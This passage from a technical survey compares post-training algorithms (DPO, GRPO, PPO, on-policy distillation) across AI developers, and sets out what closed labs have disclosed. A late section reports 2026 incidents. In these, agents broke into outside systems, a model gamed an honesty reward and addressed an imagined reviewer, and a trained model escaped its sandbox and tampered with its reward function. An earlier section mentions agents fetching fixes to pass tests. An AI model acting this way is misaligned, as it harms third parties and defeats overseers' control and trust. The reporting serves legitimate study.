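Here τ has the role of β, and π_i is the policy at the start of the current iteration instead of a permanently frozen reference model. DPO removes Z(x) by subtracting one answer's reward from another's. Moonshot instead samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average reward, r̄, in place of τ · log Z(x). It then minimises the squared difference between the two sides:

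(r − r̄ − τ · log(π/π_i))²

Each update raises the probability of answers that score above the group average and lowers that of the others, as in GRPO. But the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation or clip anything. The squared log-ratio penalizes the policy more the further it moves from π_i.

Moonshot left out the critic because it might penalize a mistake that the model later corrects, and the company wanted the model to learn from such attempts. Moonshot presented this reasoning as a conjecture and reported no run with a critic. DeepSeek made a similar argument a year later. Moonshot did compare its method with one that only imitates the best sampled answers, and found that learning from wrong answers as well required fewer samples.

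The company also tried using DPO to shorten answers. For each problem, it used the shortest correct solution as the chosen answer and longer solutions as rejected answers, including correct ones that were at least 1.5 times as long. DPO thus complemented the online training that had taught the model to reason.

### Qwen, Llama 4 and Tülu 3.1

Alibaba used two rounds of DPO for Qwen2, its general model from mid-2024. The first was offline, on a stored set of preference pairs. The second was online, on new answers from the current policy, with a reward model choosing the best and the worst. For Qwen2.5, in December 2024, Alibaba kept offline DPO and replaced online DPO with GRPO.

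For Qwen2.5, Alibaba first used DPO, with about 150,000 pairs, on maths, code, instruction following and logic, where it could check answers but found reward models unreliable. Answers that passed the checks became the chosen ones and those that failed became the rejected ones. Alibaba then used GRPO with a reward model to improve qualities such as helpfulness and conciseness, sampling eight answers per prompt. This is nearly the reverse of the practice that became common after R1, in which a checker supplies the reward for GRPO. Alibaba also prioritised prompts whose answers received widely varying scores, which serves much the same purpose as DAPO's dynamic sampling.

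Alibaba's training recipe for Qwen3, released in spring 2025, does not include DPO, and the report does not explain why Alibaba dropped it. After SFT on examples of long reasoning, Alibaba applied GRPO to 3,995 problems with checkable answers. The largest model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1% to 85.1% over 170 steps. Alibaba then used further SFT to train the model to answer with or without visible reasoning, followed by a second stage of reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. It introduced GSPO in summer 2025.

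Meta had preferred DPO to on-policy methods for Llama 3, but its April 2025 announcement of Llama 4 describes light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO to address remaining problems in response quality. Meta wrote that too much SFT or DPO could restrict the model's exploration during reinforcement learning and reduce its accuracy in reasoning, coding and maths. It removed more than half of its SFT examples because they were too easy, and during reinforcement learning it repeatedly filtered out prompts that were easy for the current model. Meta did not name the online algorithm, and it published no scores for other orders of these stages to support its explanation.

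The Allen Institute's Tülu 3.1, from February 2025, comes closer to a direct replacement of PPO with GRPO. The institute kept the SFT and DPO stages of its 8-billion-parameter model and changed only the last stage. The average over 12 evaluations rose from 64.8 to 66.3. MATH improved from 43.7 to 47.8 and GSM8K from 87.6 to 90.0, but the safety average fell from 85.5 to 81.2.

The institute also tuned the settings further for the new version, so the 1.5-point gain can't be attributed to GRPO alone. In the same team's earlier comparison of PPO with DPO, the amount of tuning changed scores by more than 1.5 points. The result still suggests that a small team could drop the critic without losing quality overall, which strengthens the engineering argument for GRPO.

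### What DPO adds before reinforcement learning

Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute documented in late 2025, is the clearest test of whether DPO is still useful when a developer also uses verifiable rewards. The institute trained the model with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. For RLVR, it started from GRPO and adopted most of the revisions above: it removed the KL penalty, raised the upper clipping limit, used a token-level loss, stopped dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, and excluded groups whose responses all received the same reward.

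Each DPO pair contrasted an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a very small Qwen model. In an ablation, more SFT on the large model's answers made Olmo worse, but using the same answers in DPO pairs improved it. By that stage, Olmo had little left to gain by imitating the large model, but it could still learn from the difference between strong and weak answers. Zephyr's developers had seen the same pattern two years earlier.

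The institute also ran RLVR from both the SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint, and starting from DPO gave better results overall. On tasks that the verifiable rewards targeted directly, the two runs could reach similar scores, because reinforcement learning made up for the SFT checkpoint's weaker start. On tasks those rewards did not cover, such as open-ended chat, the DPO model started ahead and tended to stay ahead.

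Scores for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model fit this account. On AIME 2025, it scored about 66% after SFT, 71% after DPO and 72.5% after RLVR. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, DPO raised the score from about 69% to 79%, and RLVR then lowered it to 74%. But on IFEval, DPO lowered the score from about 84% to 81%, and RLVR, whose training tasks included checkable instructions, then raised it to 89%.

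Each stage's contribution also depends on how long the developer runs it. The institute continued the RLVR run for about three more weeks to make Olmo 3.1, and the AIME 2025 score rose to 78%. DPO's gain looks larger than RLVR's in the original model partly because the institute stopped RLVR while it could still improve the model.

Meta warned against too much DPO before reinforcement learning, so Olmo 3's results may not contradict it. A long DPO stage could narrow the range of answers that reinforcement learning depends on, while a short one with strong contrasts between preferred and rejected answers may improve the model's answers without making them uniform. Meta published neither its DPO data nor any figures that would let outsiders test this explanation.

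| Developer and model | Date | Algorithms named | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | Mid-2024 | DPO on stored pairs, then on new answers | None given |
| Alibaba, Qwen2.5 | December 2024 | DPO, then GRPO | DPO for checkable tasks that reward models judge badly; none given for GRPO over PPO |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi k1.5 | January 2025 | Online mirror descent; DPO to shorten answers | A critic might punish useful detours |
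| Allen Institute, Tülu 3.1 | February 2025 | DPO, then GRPO in place of PPO | Higher scores, after further tuning |
| StepFun and Tsinghua, Open-Reasoner-Zero | February 2025 | PPO | The critic recognises repetitive text |
| ByteDance and Tsinghua, DAPO research model | March 2025 | DAPO | Plain GRPO lost variety and trained unstably |
| Sea AI Lab, Dr. GRPO research model | March 2025 | Dr. GRPO | GRPO favours long wrong answers |
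| ByteDance, VAPO research model | April 2025 | VAPO, a form of PPO | A good critic assigns credit more precisely |
| Meta, Llama 4 | April 2025 | Unnamed online reinforcement learning, then DPO | Heavy SFT or DPO restricts exploration |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | Spring 2025 | GRPO | None given |
| MiniMax, M1 | June 2025 | CISPO | Clipping removed rare but important words |
| Mistral AI, Magistral | June 2025 | Modified GRPO | Stability and variety; KL penalty not worth its computing cost |
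| Alibaba, later Qwen3 models | July 2025 | GSPO | Stable training of mixture-of-experts models |
| Allen Institute, Olmo 3 | Late 2025 | DPO, then modified GRPO | DPO gives a better start for RLVR |

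## Specialist models and on-policy distillation in 2026

By late 2025 a developer's last reinforcement learning stage often covered maths, programming, web search, chat and safety, and progress in one area could undo progress in another. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist for each area with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned one general model on the specialists' answers, and then ran GRPO on all the areas together. In 2026 several developers still trained specialists but combined them through on-policy distillation, in which the general model (the student) writes its own answers and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist (the teacher).

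### A score for every token

For a prompt x in a given area, the student π writes an answer y, and training minimises

KL(π ‖ π_T) = E[Σ_t (log π(y_t) − log π_T(y_t))], with y written by π

where π_T is the teacher for that area and each probability depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. This is called the reverse KL divergence because it averages over the student's answers instead of the teacher's. The simplest way to minimise it is to use log π_T − log π as each token's advantage and otherwise train as in PPO or GRPO.

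Suppose the student is solving an equation and writes two tokens, an x and a plus sign. The student gave x a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.6, so the advantage for x is log(0.6/0.5), or +0.18. The student gave the plus sign a probability of 0.4, but the teacher puts most of its probability on a minus sign and gives the plus sign only 0.05, so the advantage for the plus sign is log(0.05/0.4), or −2.08. The update makes x slightly more likely at that point and the plus sign much less likely, whereas GRPO would give both tokens the same advantage.

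A specialist used as the teacher thus restores the token-level feedback that was lost when GRPO dropped PPO's critic, and it needs no further training. Scoring a finished answer takes only one forward pass through the teacher, which requires about as much computing as running a reference model of the same size.

The signal also resembles InstructGPT's KL penalty, with the specialist in place of the reference model and no other reward. The derivation behind DPO implies that if a specialist were the best possible policy for its KL-penalised reward, a student that matched it would also maximise that reward, despite never being trained on it directly. Real specialists don't reach that optimum, and many developers now train them without a KL penalty, so the equivalence is only a rough guide.

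SFT on a teacher's answers also gives a signal at every token, but only in contexts the teacher wrote. If the student makes a mistake its teacher would never make, it has had no training on how to recover. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own answers, including those mistakes, which helps for much the same reason that fresh answers helped DPO.

But the signal measures agreement with the teacher, not correctness. A teacher may give a low probability to an unusual but valid step. Training a student only to match one teacher also doesn't reward it for becoming better than that teacher.

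### Why developers stopped mixing the areas

Xiaomi set out the method in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) under the name multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The model is a mixture of experts with 309 billion parameters. Xiaomi's main reason for the method was what it calls the "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. It trained teachers for search, coding, tool use, maths, general reasoning and safety, mostly with reinforcement learning, and then distilled them into one student. By default, it also added an ordinary reward for the finished answer:

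A_t = log(π_T / π) + α · A_outcome

A_outcome can be a GRPO advantage, weighted by α. With this term, the student can in principle surpass its teachers, because the term rewards correct answers even where the teacher would have written something else.

DeepSeek released V4 as a preview in April 2026, and the larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), post-training largely followed V3.2's pipeline, but distillation from more than ten teachers entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage. DeepSeek writes that this practically avoids the performance loss common when developers average several models' weights or train on mixed tasks.

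NVIDIA gave a more specific reason in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), its June report on a 550-billion-parameter model. As the number of tasks grows, each one contributes fewer examples to a batch, which weakens its signal and makes the tasks harder to balance. Each batch in NVIDIA's mixed stage had 8,192 answers, 16 per prompt, or 512 prompts. NVIDIA lists about 15 tasks, from terminal use to long documents, so an even split would give each one roughly 34 prompts.

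The method also suits a large organisation, because a team working on search can improve its specialist without checking every change against the maths team's results. NVIDIA developed the student and its teachers in parallel, and many of the teachers had their own SFT data. Xiaomi says one advantage of the method is that developers can easily add a teacher without restructuring the rest of the pipeline.

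None of this shows that mixing must fail. For *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese developer Zhipu AI trained on maths, science, code and reasoning with tools in a single GRPO run and reports stable, significant gains in all four. Those tasks have a lot in common, though, and conflicts are more likely between goals such as safety and helpfulness. Xiaomi compared its method with ordinary reinforcement learning on a maths test and a programming test, and presents the resulting curves as evidence for distillation. A full comparison would also have to count the computing used for the teachers. DeepSeek asserts that its method avoids losses, but its description of the method includes no comparison with V3.2's mixed stage.

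Distillation doesn't entirely remove the conflicts either. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that a developer still has to decide which teacher is relevant, how much weight to give it and what to do when teachers' behaviours clash. For example, a request to explain a proof to a child could reasonably go to the maths teacher or the chat teacher.

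### Training the specialists

Most of the reinforcement learning in these recipes is done on the specialist models. DeepSeek trained each of V4's specialists with SFT and then GRPO, using settings close to those of its earlier models. Besides covering different subjects, the specialists were trained for different levels of reasoning effort. V4 offers three levels, and DeepSeek trained different specialists for them, with different length penalties and maximum lengths.

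NVIDIA trained its teachers in more varied ways. The software engineering teacher went through SFT, then reinforcement learning on single steps of a task, then GRPO on whole tasks. In the GRPO stage, it could take up to 200 turns to repair a program before hidden tests determined the reward. The search teacher was trained with SFT alone. Much of the final model's ability therefore came from GRPO, but not all of it.

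Even tests can be vulnerable to reward hacking. A coding agent can sometimes find the official fix in the project's version history, or download it, and pass the tests without solving the problem. NVIDIA deleted all the later history from its training environments and blocked commands that could fetch it from the internet.

For tasks without a checker, DeepSeek trains V4's specialists with a generative reward model, which reasons in text about an answer and judges it against a written list of criteria. This replaces reward models that output a single number, like the one whose errors R1 had learned to exploit. DeepSeek uses the policy itself as the judge and trains its judging and answering together. DeepSeek describes the scores as highly robust and says the approach needs few human annotations, but gives no figures there. A model that judges its own answers may miss the faults it tends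 to produce.

NVIDIA found that larger and more capable policies exploit reward models more often, especially when the reward model is weaker than the policy. Reward models that reason before scoring helped, but substantial failures remained, so NVIDIA built a larger reward model of this kind from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself.

### How much the students learned

Xiaomi and NVIDIA both published scores for the student before and after distillation and for the best teacher. The table shows five tests that appear in both reports, though in different versions in some cases, so the scores are best compared within each model:

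| Benchmark | MiMo before | MiMo teacher | MiMo after | Nemotron before | Nemotron teacher | Nemotron after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 65.8 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| Tau-Bench Telecom (customer service with tools) | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 82.7 | 94.0 | 92.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 87.4 | 92.4 | 89.0 |
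| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 31.0 | 51.0 | 44.4 |
| HLE (expert-level questions) | 21.2 | 21.2 (itself) | 22.1 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 |

Xiaomi's results are good but don't quite support its claim that distillation preserves the "peak performance of the strongest teacher across all domains". On seven of its 12 benchmarks, the best teacher was a separate specialist. The student slightly surpassed that teacher on five of them but fell 0.8 points short on SWE-Bench Verified and 6.3 points short on BrowseComp. On the other five benchmarks, no specialist was better than the student, which served as its own teacher. Among these, its score for creative writing fell from 90.1 to 86.2, while its score on difficult chat prompts rose from 50.0 to 54.1.

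NVIDIA ran two rounds of distillation. It distilled the first group of teachers into the student, trained more teachers starting from that improved student, and then distilled the old and new teachers together. The second round raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, from 50.8 to 54.0. The score on GDPval, a set of professional office tasks, stayed at 46.7, and the LiveCodeBench score fell from 90.0 to 89.0.

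The student's final score on Terminal-Bench was four points above the teacher's 50.0. NVIDIA attributes the gain to skills learned from other teachers, because the student did especially well on data-science tasks, which resemble office work. A student with ten or more teachers can combine abilities that no single teacher has.

On HLE, by contrast, the student closed only 17% of the gap to its teacher. NVIDIA had built that teacher by fine-tuning the student on a large set of reasoning data, much of it generated by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and then applying reinforcement learning. The teacher had learned approaches that the student rarely tried. If the student almost never begins such an approach, the teacher has few chances to reward it. The teacher's probabilities also become less reliable on the unfamiliar text that the student writes instead.

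A similar mismatch affected the teachers that had their own SFT data. NVIDIA's solution was a short warmup, in which it fine-tuned the student on a little of the teachers' data before distillation:

| Benchmark | Student before | Distilled without warmup | Distilled with warmup | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| HLE | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

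Distillation closed about a tenth of the gap on BrowseComp without the warmup and two thirds with it. NVIDIA interprets this as evidence that the warmup made the teachers' scoring more informative, which is plausible. But the table doesn't include a student that received the warmup without distillation, so some of the gain may come from SFT on the teachers' data, the older method that distillation was supposed to improve on.

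NVIDIA's "before" model had already been through reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, so the results show that distillation added a lot beyond that stage. But the gains came partly from the teachers' extra compute and new data, which included answers from other companies' models, as well as from the distillation loss. A student given the same resources in a longer mixed run might also have closed part of the gap.

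### One token or the whole vocabulary

Developers disagree about how much of the teacher's output to use. In the equation example, the teacher gave the plus sign a probability of 0.05 and the minus sign 0.95, while the student gave them 0.4 and 0.6. The exact KL divergence at that position, calculated from the probabilities of both signs, is 0.56. An estimate based only on the token the student wrote is 2.08 for a plus and −0.46 for a minus. These estimates average 0.56 over many answers, but they make each update quite noisy.

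DeepSeek rejected the single-token estimate because of this variance, which it says often makes training unstable. It calculates the exact divergence over the whole vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. At two bytes per number, storing the teacher's output for one million-token answer would take 200 gigabytes. DeepSeek instead stores the much smaller output of the teacher's last internal layer and reconstructs the probabilities when it needs them. It also sorts the training examples by teacher, so a GPU has to hold only one teacher's output layer in memory at a time.

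*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system with twelve specialist teachers for a model with 250 billion parameters. Each prompt goes to only one teacher, so the computing needed for the teachers doesn't grow with their number.

NVIDIA came to the opposite conclusion. In preliminary experiments, matching the teacher's probabilities over the full vocabulary or its most likely tokens did not improve results, and on some agent tasks, including Terminal-Bench, it performed consistently worse than the single-token estimate. NVIDIA suspects that when the student's text is unfamiliar to the teacher, copying every probability also copies the teacher's noise.

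An experiment in *MOPD* (2026), which shares authors with Xiaomi's report, suggests a way to reconcile these findings. When the teachers had been trained by reinforcement learning from the student's own starting model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3, the two losses gave similar results. Replacing the maths teacher with a stronger, separately trained Qwen3 model made training with the single-token loss less stable and lowered scores on two of the five benchmarks. With the loss over the most likely tokens, training collapsed at around step 18, and those two scores fell from about 52% and 65% to below 1%.

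If this result holds more widely, the choice depends on how closely teacher and student are related. NVIDIA's teachers had their own SFT data, so they may have been too different for the student to copy in full. The student's size could also matter. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) finds that matching several tokens works better overall for a document-reading model with only 0.8 billion parameters, and suggests that a small student needs the extra information.

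The direction of the KL divergence also affects how quickly the student learns. Suppose a good solution starts with a token to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.9 and the student 0.001, with the rest going to one other token. Reverse KL weights its update by the student's probability, so the gradient on the good token's score is only about 0.009 in size. Forward KL averages over the teacher's probabilities and gives a gradient of about 0.9, a hundred times larger. Even exact reverse KL will therefore be slow to teach a step that the student almost never takes, which may partly explain NVIDIA's weak result on HLE.

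*Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a small model for engineering tasks, uses forward KL on the student's own answers. Its loss uses the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups the rest into one category. The drawback of forward KL is that the student has to cover everything the teacher might write, even if it lacks the capacity to do it all well. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* favors reverse KL because it concentrates the student on the continuations in which the teacher is most confident.

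All of these tests come from teams that use distillation in their own models. The tests compare versions of distillation with each other much more often than with an alternative method, so they are better evidence about how to distil than about whether distillation is the right method to use.

### Models finished in other ways

Zhipu AI also used on-policy distillation for GLM-5, but to restore abilities rather than to combine separate specialists. After SFT, it trained one model in sequence on reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation, and each stage could weaken what the model had learned earlier. In a short final stage, the company used checkpoints from the end of earlier stages as teachers and took prompts from each teacher's training data. *GLM-5* describes this stage without giving scores from before and after it, so the size of the recovery is unknown.

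Distillation needs fewer sampled answers per prompt than GRPO. In its reasoning stage, Zhipu AI sampled 32 answers to each prompt to compute GRPO's baseline. For distillation it needed only one, which let it increase throughput with a batch size of 1,024. NVIDIA also settled on one answer per prompt for distillation after finding no benefit from more.

Distilling from a model's own earlier versions should largely avoid the mismatch that troubled NVIDIA, because teacher and student share most of their training. Some developers now use both kinds of teacher. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that the teachers for Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 include a frozen copy of the student, which keeps the student from drifting on prompts where a specialist would push it into unfamiliar territory. NVIDIA did something similar for Nemotron 3.5 Super in October 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and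 Lightning* (2026) lists a mix of 30% for an alignment teacher, 20% for each of three vision and video teachers, and 10% for a "self-anchor".

Neither the smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning nor Mellum 2, from the software company JetBrains, had a distillation stage of this kind. Mellum 2's post-training ends with a variant of GRPO on verifiable rewards. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could check the answer to every prompt in the data, so JetBrains didn't need a reward model and avoided the errors that come with one. JetBrains also released the long-reasoning and direct-answer versions as separate models, so it never had to merge them.

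Microsoft presented MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters, as a product of its own reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI (2026) reports scores of 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. It says it included helpfulness and safety training in the same reinforcement learning runs, which it calls "climbs". This is similar to the mixed training that DeepSeek abandoned.

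Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* adds that the company used no distillation from third-party models, because it wanted to account for everything that shaped the model. This does not rule out distillation within the company, and a reader's notes on the technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, indicate that Microsoft distilled the model's own earlier versions to restore or continue progress during reinforcement learning, much as Zhipu AI did. NVIDIA, by contrast, took much of its reasoning teacher's SFT data from a third-party model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The finished teacher came within a point of that model, or surpassed it, on five of six reasoning tests.

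### What remains of the original choice

These recipes use at least two algorithms to train a model. Developers trained most of the specialists with GRPO or a revised version of it. The loss used to train the released weights may be a KL divergence with no reward, as in DeepSeek-V4, or may combine a KL divergence with a reward, as in MiMo-V2-Flash. NVIDIA and Zhipu AI kept PPO's clipped objective and replaced only the advantage, so much of their reinforcement learning software could stay the same.

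The change also moves work to earlier stages of training. The last stage needs one answer per prompt and no critic, reward model or checker, but only because the developer has already trained up to a dozen specialists. Companies with enough staff and computing to train them at the same time gain the most. For a small team with a few checkable tasks, as with Mellum 2, a single GRPO run is still simpler.

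The pipelines that Xiaomi, Zhipu AI, DeepSeek and NVIDIA describe for these four models do not include DPO, and none of the companies explains why. One likely reason is that DPO's main practical advantage was avoiding the need to generate text during training, and a developer that runs reinforcement learning for ten specialists has already built the systems to generate it. The clearest recent use of DPO is still Olmo 3, in late 2025, where it prepared the model for reinforcement learning.

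Training still uses comparisons between answers, even without DPO's loss. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's generative reward model scores and ranks two answers to the same prompt, and the chat teacher learns from those scores over several rounds of reinforcement learning. Two years earlier, NVIDIA had trained Nemotron-4 340B directly on ranked pairs. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, preferences affect the student only indirectly, through the reward model and then the teacher, and the student can inherit errors from either.

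## What closed developers have and have not disclosed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI keep the weights of their strongest models private, as Meta has done since Muse Spark, the successor to Llama 4. They publish long documents about what these models can do and what harm they might cause, but much less about their training. OpenAI and Anthropic documented their use of PPO before the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, and GRPO came later, so neither company was rejecting DPO or GRPO when it first used PPO.

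### OpenAI from GPT-4 to Astra

In the main text of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to describe the model's size, hardware, data or "training method", citing competition and safety. But a later chart in the report labels the post-trained model "ppo". The appended *GPT-4 System Card*, which covers the model's risks, also names PPO as the algorithm and describes the same three training steps as for InstructGPT. This seems to be the last time OpenAI named the optimiser behind a flagship model.

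The GPT-4 system card gives more detail about the rewards than about PPO itself. OpenAI had found that after ordinary RLHF the model sometimes gave harmful answers and sometimes refused harmless requests. It added a second reward from a "rule-based reward model", which was GPT-4 with a set of written rules. This model classified each answer, for example as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, a harmful answer or a safe answer. OpenAI gave the policy extra reward for refusing prompts it knew to be harmful and for answering prompts it knew to be safe.

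OpenAI then had to balance the two rewards. If the reward model gives a harmful but helpful answer 2.0 and a polite refusal 0.5, the extra reward for refusing has to exceed 1.5 before PPO reinforces the refusal over the harmful answer. OpenAI calculated weights to overcome such preferences and rewrote some of the reward model's conflicting training data. It also added synthetic examples of good refusals to the SFT stage, because PPO can reinforce only responses that the policy already sometimes writes.

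To reduce invented facts, OpenAI had GPT-4 answer a prompt, list the errors in its own answer and rewrite the answer without them. If a second check found no errors, OpenAI kept the original and the rewrite as a preference pair. Otherwise it repeated the process, up to five times. OpenAI added these pairs to the reward model's training data, but they would have suited DPO equally well, so a developer's use of preference pairs does not show which optimiser it used.

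The GPT-4 system card omits β, λ, the number of prompts and any comparison with other ways of using the same rankings. Labellers preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 user prompts, but GPT-4 also had a stronger pretrained model, so the result shows little about PPO. The disclosure covers only the version OpenAI launched in March 2023, and OpenAI could have changed its method in any later update.

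When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it attributed the model's reasoning to a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm, which it did not name. It reported that accuracy rose as it used more compute for this training. That was an important disclosure about how much reinforcement learning could achieve, but any of the online algorithms could produce the same trend, so it does not show which one OpenAI used.

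OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes "new, scalable alignment techniques" for training larger models with data derived from smaller ones. That data could be example answers for SFT, preference pairs for DPO or labels for a reward model, so the description is consistent with almost any loss. In September 2026, OpenAI attributed part of GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour to improvements in "our grading during reinforcement learning". PPO, GRPO and their variants all need grades, so the phrase does not show which of them OpenAI used.

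### Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta

Anthropic's clearest statement about an optimiser is still its 2022 paper on a helpful and harmless assistant, which used PPO. Its May 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models instead lists human feedback, training on selected character traits and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. These terms describe the source of the training signal, which Anthropic could turn into updates with PPO, GRPO or DPO.

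Google has disclosed more about its small open models than about Gemini. For the first Gemma models, in early 2024, it used a variant of REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that raises the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward and needs no critic. Google added a KL penalty, as OpenAI had done. For Gemma 3, in March 2025, it named a different method, BOND, which trains the policy to write answers like those best-of-N sampling would select.

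If there are no ties, best-of-N sampling multiplies an answer's probability by

N · q^(N−1)

where q is the share of the original model's answers that score lower. With N at 4, an answer that beats 90% of the others becomes about 2.9 times as likely, and a median answer becomes half as likely. BOND builds this shift into the policy, so that users get the benefit from a single sample. Google combined it with two techniques that average the weights of several reward models or several policies.

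The Gemma reports show that Google had working alternatives to PPO, DPO and GRPO and used them in released models, but they are only partial evidence about Gemini. Gemma 3 has at most 27 billion parameters and relied heavily on distillation from a larger model, so a method that suited it might not suit a much larger reasoning model. In its Gemini 2.5 report, Google describes rewards from verifiers and from generative models. It also says that changes to its reinforcement learning algorithm kept longer training runs stable, but doesn't specify the changes.

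xAI has disclosed less. In its July 2025 announcement of Grok 4, it described reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs. It credited new infrastructure and algorithmic work for making this possible but did not name the algorithm.

Meta used to be the most open of the five, but its Llama reports are a poor guide to Muse Spark because it changed its method with every generation and may well have changed it again. It used PPO for Llama 2, DPO for Llama 3, and an unnamed online algorithm followed by light DPO for Llama 4, all in less than two years.

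### What the 2026 pauses reveal

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's account of its response contains indirect evidence about training. In a post of 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it had immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company as saying it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, when the company restarted it after setting new safety and security requirements.

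These statements show that OpenAI uses large reinforcement learning runs to develop models for release. They also suggest that the training is online. Offline DPO trains on stored pairs of answers, so a developer that used only offline DPO would have had little reason to pause training over what its models might do with tools. The pause gives little indication of whether OpenAI uses PPO, GRPO or an unpublished online algorithm, since in each case the policy generates answers and acts in an environment during training. It also does not rule out a DPO stage before or after the large run.

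Anthropic has disclosed more about its training environments, the tasks and graders from which a model earns rewards. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company paused the higher-risk environments for several weeks after its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Earlier that year, in February, it had discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks.

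Anthropic's honesty reward was probably a judgement by another model rather than a check with one right answer, because a model could satisfy it by adding caveats. If so, Anthropic combines model-graded and checkable rewards, as DeepSeek did in the last stage of R1. The post supports that inference fairly well, but it contains nothing about a critic, a group baseline, clipping or a KL penalty.

Anthropic also knowingly trained a model on 80 exploitable environments. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree. This is evidence that flawed rewards can teach harmful behaviour, but Anthropic did not compare optimisers, so the experiment can't show whether PPO or GRPO makes the problem worse.

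Fortune (2026) reports that both companies pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. Changing the algorithm would not fix a bad environment, since both PPO and GRPO can reinforce an answer that earned its reward by exploiting a bug. Anthropic wrote in a later assessment of the incidents that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

### Products, interviews and former staff

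OpenAI added DPO to its fine-tuning service in December 2024, and in 2025 it began to offer reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a grader. These products show that OpenAI can run DPO reliably, but they are weak evidence of how it trains its own models, although people sometimes cite them for that purpose.

DPO suits a fine-tuning service, which has to work on thousands of datasets the developer has never seen, at a predictable price and without an engineer watching each run. Customers usually bring a small, fixed set of examples and start from a model that has already been through post-training. DPO's advantages as a product matter less for OpenAI's own models, because OpenAI can generate fresh answers, have them labelled and spend weeks tuning a difficult algorithm. The name "reinforcement fine-tuning" is even less informative, because it identifies the kind of feedback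 but not the update.

Interviews can be better evidence if a named employee says which algorithm the company used for a particular model, but most public remarks are less specific. An employee who mentions "RL" may mean PPO or a related algorithm, and Meta counted rejection sampling as a reinforcement learning algorithm in its Llama 2 paper. Staff also work under confidentiality agreements and may know only one stage of the training pipeline.

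Careers and research papers are even weaker evidence of a developer's training methods. John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper, left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024 and joined the new company Thinking Machines Lab within about six months. These moves do not show that Anthropic used PPO that autumn, or that his later work describes OpenAI's methods. Papers by current staff are also limited evidence. The Google DeepMind team that compared online and offline training used IPO on T5 models, which does not show that Google used IPO for Gemini.

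### Claims about "frontier labs"

Outside surveys can make the evidence look broader than it is. Lambert and Timbers write that closed recipes in 2024 used "many stages of RLHF", but give no source. They may be right, and Lambert's experience gives his judgement some weight, but RLHF could mean PPO, DPO or rejection sampling. They also describe multi-teacher distillation as a pattern across frontier models in 2026. Their 2026 examples come from Xiaomi, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Moonshot, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, not all of which used it, and none comes from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI or Meta.

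OpenAI and Anthropic run reinforcement learning on such a large scale that DPO is very unlikely to have replaced online training at either company. Either could still use DPO for one stage, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3, and an outsider couldn't tell. The claim that frontier labs all moved from PPO to DPO fits the recent evidence badly, and is probably a generalisation from Llama 3 and the many small open models that followed Zephyr.

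Developers that publish their methods did not all move to GRPO, contrary to a claim that spread after DeepSeek-R1. MiniMax used CISPO, Moonshot used online mirror descent, and ByteDance developed a form of PPO alongside DAPO. Closed developers could quite plausibly be using GRPO, because its memory savings grow with model size. But a company with enough computing power and staff needs those savings less, and may have a critic that works.

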